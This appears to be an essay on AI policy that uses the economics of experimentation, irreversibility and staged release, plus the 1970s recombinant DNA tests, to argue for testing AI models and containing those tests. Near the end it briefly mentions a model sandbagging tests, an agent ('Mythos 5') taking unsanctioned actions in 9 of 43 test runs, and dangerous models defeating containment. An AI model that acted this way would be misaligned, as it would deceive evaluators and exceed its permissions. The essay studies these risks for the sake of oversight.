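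At a price of 1, both theories predict that half the customers will buy, so sales at that price can never show which theory is right, and the seller never changes it. The best price is about 0.78 if the first theory is true and 1.33 if the second is, and switching to the correct one would raise revenue by 7 to 9%. Charging a different price for a while would reveal which theory is right. A safety filter that is always on creates the same problem, because a dangerous model and a harmless one then produce the same record.

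The seller in this example considers only the next sale. Rothschild's seller plans ahead but may still give up on the better price after an unlucky run, because experiments cost money now and pay off later. This result depends on the seller valuing the future less than the present. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that without such discounting, a related strategy leads to complete learning. Someone who cares a lot about the long run therefore has less justification for never trying an option. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) adds that a strategy can be the best on average across all the situations the seller thought possible, but it may still do poorly in the one the seller actually faces.

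None of this is a general argument for lifting restrictions. A gambler who tries a bad slot machine loses a coin and can walk away, but some AI experiments can't be undone.

### When a step cannot be undone

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined irreversible choices in 1974, using the example of developing a wilderness. Their reasoning also fits an AI developer deciding whether to publish a model's files. Suppose an open-weight model is worth +10 a year if safe and −200 a year if dangerous, the chance of danger is 4%, and only the next two years matter. Release is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6 a year on average, or 3.2 over the two years if the developer publishes now.

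If the truth will come out within a year anyway, waiting is better. The developer gives up the first year, then publishes only if the model is safe. This strategy is worth 0.96 × 10 = 9.6. A developer who overlooked the coming news would value waiting at 1.6. The difference of 8 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

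Irreversible actions can still be right. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, and that people then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. If delay made the developer worse off by another 7, for instance because users would turn to a more dangerous rival, publishing now would be slightly better.

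The argument also assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, where only development produces the information. An oil company must drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest case more typical of environmental decisions. They added that even where development is the only way to learn, it matters how much development is needed, since one exploratory well may be enough without building the whole oil field.

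What an unguarded model can do on a simulated network is like the value of the plants, because researchers can study it without releasing the model. How millions of people will change their habits around a new chatbot is more like the oil.

### Whether time or use does the teaching

Two economic models of AI reach opposite conclusions because they differ on this point. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, time does the teaching. Industries switch one by one to a powerful new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. A disaster that is going to happen does so after 20 years on average, however many industries have switched, and half of those that have switched cannot go back. With µ₀ as the initial chance and λ as the yearly rate of arrival (0.05), the chance that remains after t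 quiet years is

µ(t) = µ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (µ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − µ₀).

It falls to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, it takes almost 60, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

These long delays depend on evidence arriving slowly. If testing could reveal the danger ten times as fast, the estimate would fall to 8.4% in two years instead of 20. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and they suggest experimentation as a topic for later work.

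*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that society learns about harms through use. If a technology is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first of two periods equals the share of possible users who have it. When society can withdraw the technology, this assumption favours releasing it to everyone or to nobody. With the payoffs used earlier and a 10% chance of danger, a full release loses 11 on average in the first period. It gains 9 on average in the second, because society keeps the model only if it is safe. The total is −2, so a full release is not quite worthwhile, but a third period would add another 9 and bring the total to +7.

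If release is irreversible, the best share may lie in between. Let x be the share of users who get the technology first, µ the chance of danger, b the benefit and d the damage, so that b = 10 and d = 210. Society gives the technology to everyone else in the second period unless it has noticed a danger. Without discounting, the expected total is

(1 + x) × (b − µd) + µ × x × (1 − x) × (d − b).

The first part is the plan's value if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning, which is the chance that the technology is dangerous multiplied by the chance of noticing the danger, the share of users still unexposed, and the loss each of them avoids. This value is zero if nobody gets the technology, because there is nothing to learn from, and also if everybody does, because nobody is left to protect.

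At a 4% chance of danger, a developer who ignored the value of learning would release the model to everyone at once, but the best first step is to release it to 60% of users. At 5%, the same developer would never release it, but the best first step is to release it to 47.5% of users. This matches Gans's general finding that learning from irreversible use makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. At the original 10%, releasing the model to any share of users isn't worth the risk, so the developer needs evidence from a source other than public use.

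Gans's model is optimistic about detection. If society noticed a danger only a tenth as often, as it might with a poor monitor, the staged release at 5% would no longer be worth it. But Gans has a good argument against relying on laboratories alone. They can find a technology's direct effects but may miss those that appear once many people adapt to it. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short trial and change behaviour later. The two models therefore suit different harms. Gans's describes slow social effects better, but a dangerous capability is no reason for an early release if a laboratory can measure it.

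### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back. Both larger scale and the passage of time reveal information. The two can interact, since some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for long enough.

A regulator wants to control a firm without knowing what the firm has learned or exactly what the firm wants. The regulator assumes that the technology is either good or bad, that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator does, and that the firm is more inclined to gamble than society is. The firm's payoff is g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is increasing and convex. Such a firm takes an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

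Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee in the worst case. It works as follows.

1. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows at each date.
2. It makes that path a cap. The firm pays nothing below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it.
3. As scale or time brings news, the regulator decides how far to raise the cap.

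If the firm knows nothing extra, no rule can beat the regulator's own best path. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, anything that persuades it to hold back gives society an even stronger reason to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can have only a finite number of sizes, no other rule gives this guarantee without also giving the regulator a reason to abandon the rule later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), studied learning from experiments alone and recommended a fixed tax on risky research, with a hard limit on how much a firm may do.

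The guarantee is limited by what the regulator itself knows. In the worst case, the firm always goes as fast as the law allows, and society gains nothing from the firm's private knowledge. This gives regulators a strong reason to run tests or demand the results. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the limits should be or who should set them.

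### Tumour-virus genes in bacteria

Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into the common bacterium *E. coli*. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, colleagues objected because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous, and nobody knew what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1974 Berg and other scientists asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. They had a plausible conjecture of harm but no evidence for it, and the pause made evidence harder to get.

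Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led a direct test of the fear. They replaced SV40 with polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in rodents but is not known to infect people. This limited the damage an escape could do. It also made infection easy to detect, because infected mice produce antibodies. At a maximum-containment facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the team put polyoma DNA into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection.

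The results appeared in *Science* in 1979. Bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, infected no mice by either route. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of the ring and injected it, it caused infection, so the DNA still worked. They also put two copies of the polyoma DNA, joined end to end, into a virus that infects bacteria. Injections of this virus infected mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

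Experiments like this make it easier to rule out rare events, because researchers can use enormous doses. Suppose 100 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the chance of infection per mouse. If every bacterium has the same independent chance of starting an infection, the experiment amounts to 100 billion trials, and the limit is 3 in 100 billion per bacterium. Researchers testing software can similarly lower the limit by running a model thousands of times in a simulation, if the runs are independent.

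Many people took the experiments as evidence that recombinant DNA research in general was safe. Critics, including the biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon in *Nature* later that year, objected that the results did not support such a broad conclusion. The team had tested one virus in one weakened strain, and some of the injections had caused infections. Other combinations of genes and bacteria might behave differently.

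The critics had a point about the general claim. Suppose that the escape of a working tumour virus made up half of the total chance of danger. Even a perfect test for it would have a sensitivity of only 50% for danger in general, below the 57% needed in the earlier example to be useful for the wider decision. The experiments were informative on the narrower question of whether such bacteria would easily give animals the virus, and opponents of the research could no longer simply assume that they would.

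Fortunately, nobody had to base the whole decision on the polyoma experiments. By 1978, scientists in the United States had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA. NIH substantially revised its guidelines that December, before the polyoma papers appeared, and then revised them about every three months. It relaxed the rules gradually as experience grew, and could have tightened them again.

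### Whether regulation should wait for evidence

AI policy has no agreed equivalent of those guidelines, and people disagree about who should have to produce evidence first. Those who want evidence of harm before regulation argue that AI's benefits are already visible while many of its harms are speculative. Rules can also do damage before they take effect. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

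Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against such a standard in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), saying that it rewards companies for not looking for risks. They compare calls to wait for proof with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt, and they want the first regulations to make companies produce evidence about risks.

The example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a developer gains 10 from any release and bears none of the harm. The test clears 86.5% of models, including the dangerous ones it misses.

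| Rule | Developer's gain without a test | Developer's gain with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Release is legal until somebody shows danger | 10 | 8.65 |
| Release is legal only after a clear result | 0 | 8.65 |

Under the first rule, the developer loses 1.35 by testing, even if the test is free, so it releases the model untested and society gets −11 on average. Under the second rule, the developer tests, and society gets 6.55. But the second rule also gives the developer a reason to choose a test that misses danger, so someone else has to choose the test or check its quality. If no good test exists, the second rule can keep a safe model off the market indefinitely, as in Rothschild's trap.

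Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal. The good outcome is relevant, but it doesn't prove that going ahead was the right choice. In the example, releasing the model untested is a bad bet even though it turns out well nine times in ten.

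Some specialists in uplift trials take a third position. They accept trials that finish after a release, but only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which rules out open-weight models. Even with a closed model, the developer can withdraw access but can't take back answers the model has already given. New safeguards can also take months to build, so the developer needs to have them ready before the trial's results are in.

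Much of the dispute goes away if people distinguish between banning a product and requiring a test. It is reasonable to ask for good evidence before banning a useful product, but asking for the same evidence before requiring a test is circular, because the test is how anyone would get it. In the example, a 10% suspicion justifies the test even though it is far from proof that the model is dangerous.

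### Conditions for running the test

A test is easier to justify if its organisers write down beforehand which result would lead to which decision. If they would release the model whatever the result, or withhold it whatever the result, the test adds risk without improving the decision. Writing this down also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Developers should also decide when to stop testing. Suppose that a developer can repeat a test and that its errors are independent. Two clear results would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%, then to 0.12%. A flag from a third test would raise it only to about 2.2%, still below the 4.8% at which release breaks even, so one more test could not change the decision. But errors are often not independent. A model that sandbags a test once will probably sandbag a repeat, so the developer would learn more from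 a different kind of test.

Another kind of stopping rule limits harm. In AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a laboratory that ran one agent at a time and stopped at the first such action would stop after about five runs on average. Its estimate of the rate would be much less precise, but it would know enough to move the work into a simulation. The rule works only if somebody watches the agent as it runs.

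Small steps help when each one reveals something and the organisers can reverse it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause because they can expose harms while there is still time to limit the damage. A laboratory might begin with a simulated network, then allow a fixed set of downloads, and only later consider any contact with the outside world. Even a small step can be unsafe, because a single agent with a live connection can do irreversible damage.

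Containment has to come first, and it has to improve as the possible accident gets worse. The test remains worthwhile only while

P(danger) × P(accident, given danger) × cost of the accident < value of the information.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and testing it has a value of 6.55, the test is worth its risk only when the chance of a dangerous model causing an accident is below 1% for a loss of 6,550, or below 0.01% for a loss of 655,000. Dangerous models are also the most likely to defeat the containment, so safe tests on weaker models are poor evidence that it will hold. When researchers can't make an accident unlikely enough, they can test a harmless substitute for the thing they fear, as Rowe and Martin did.
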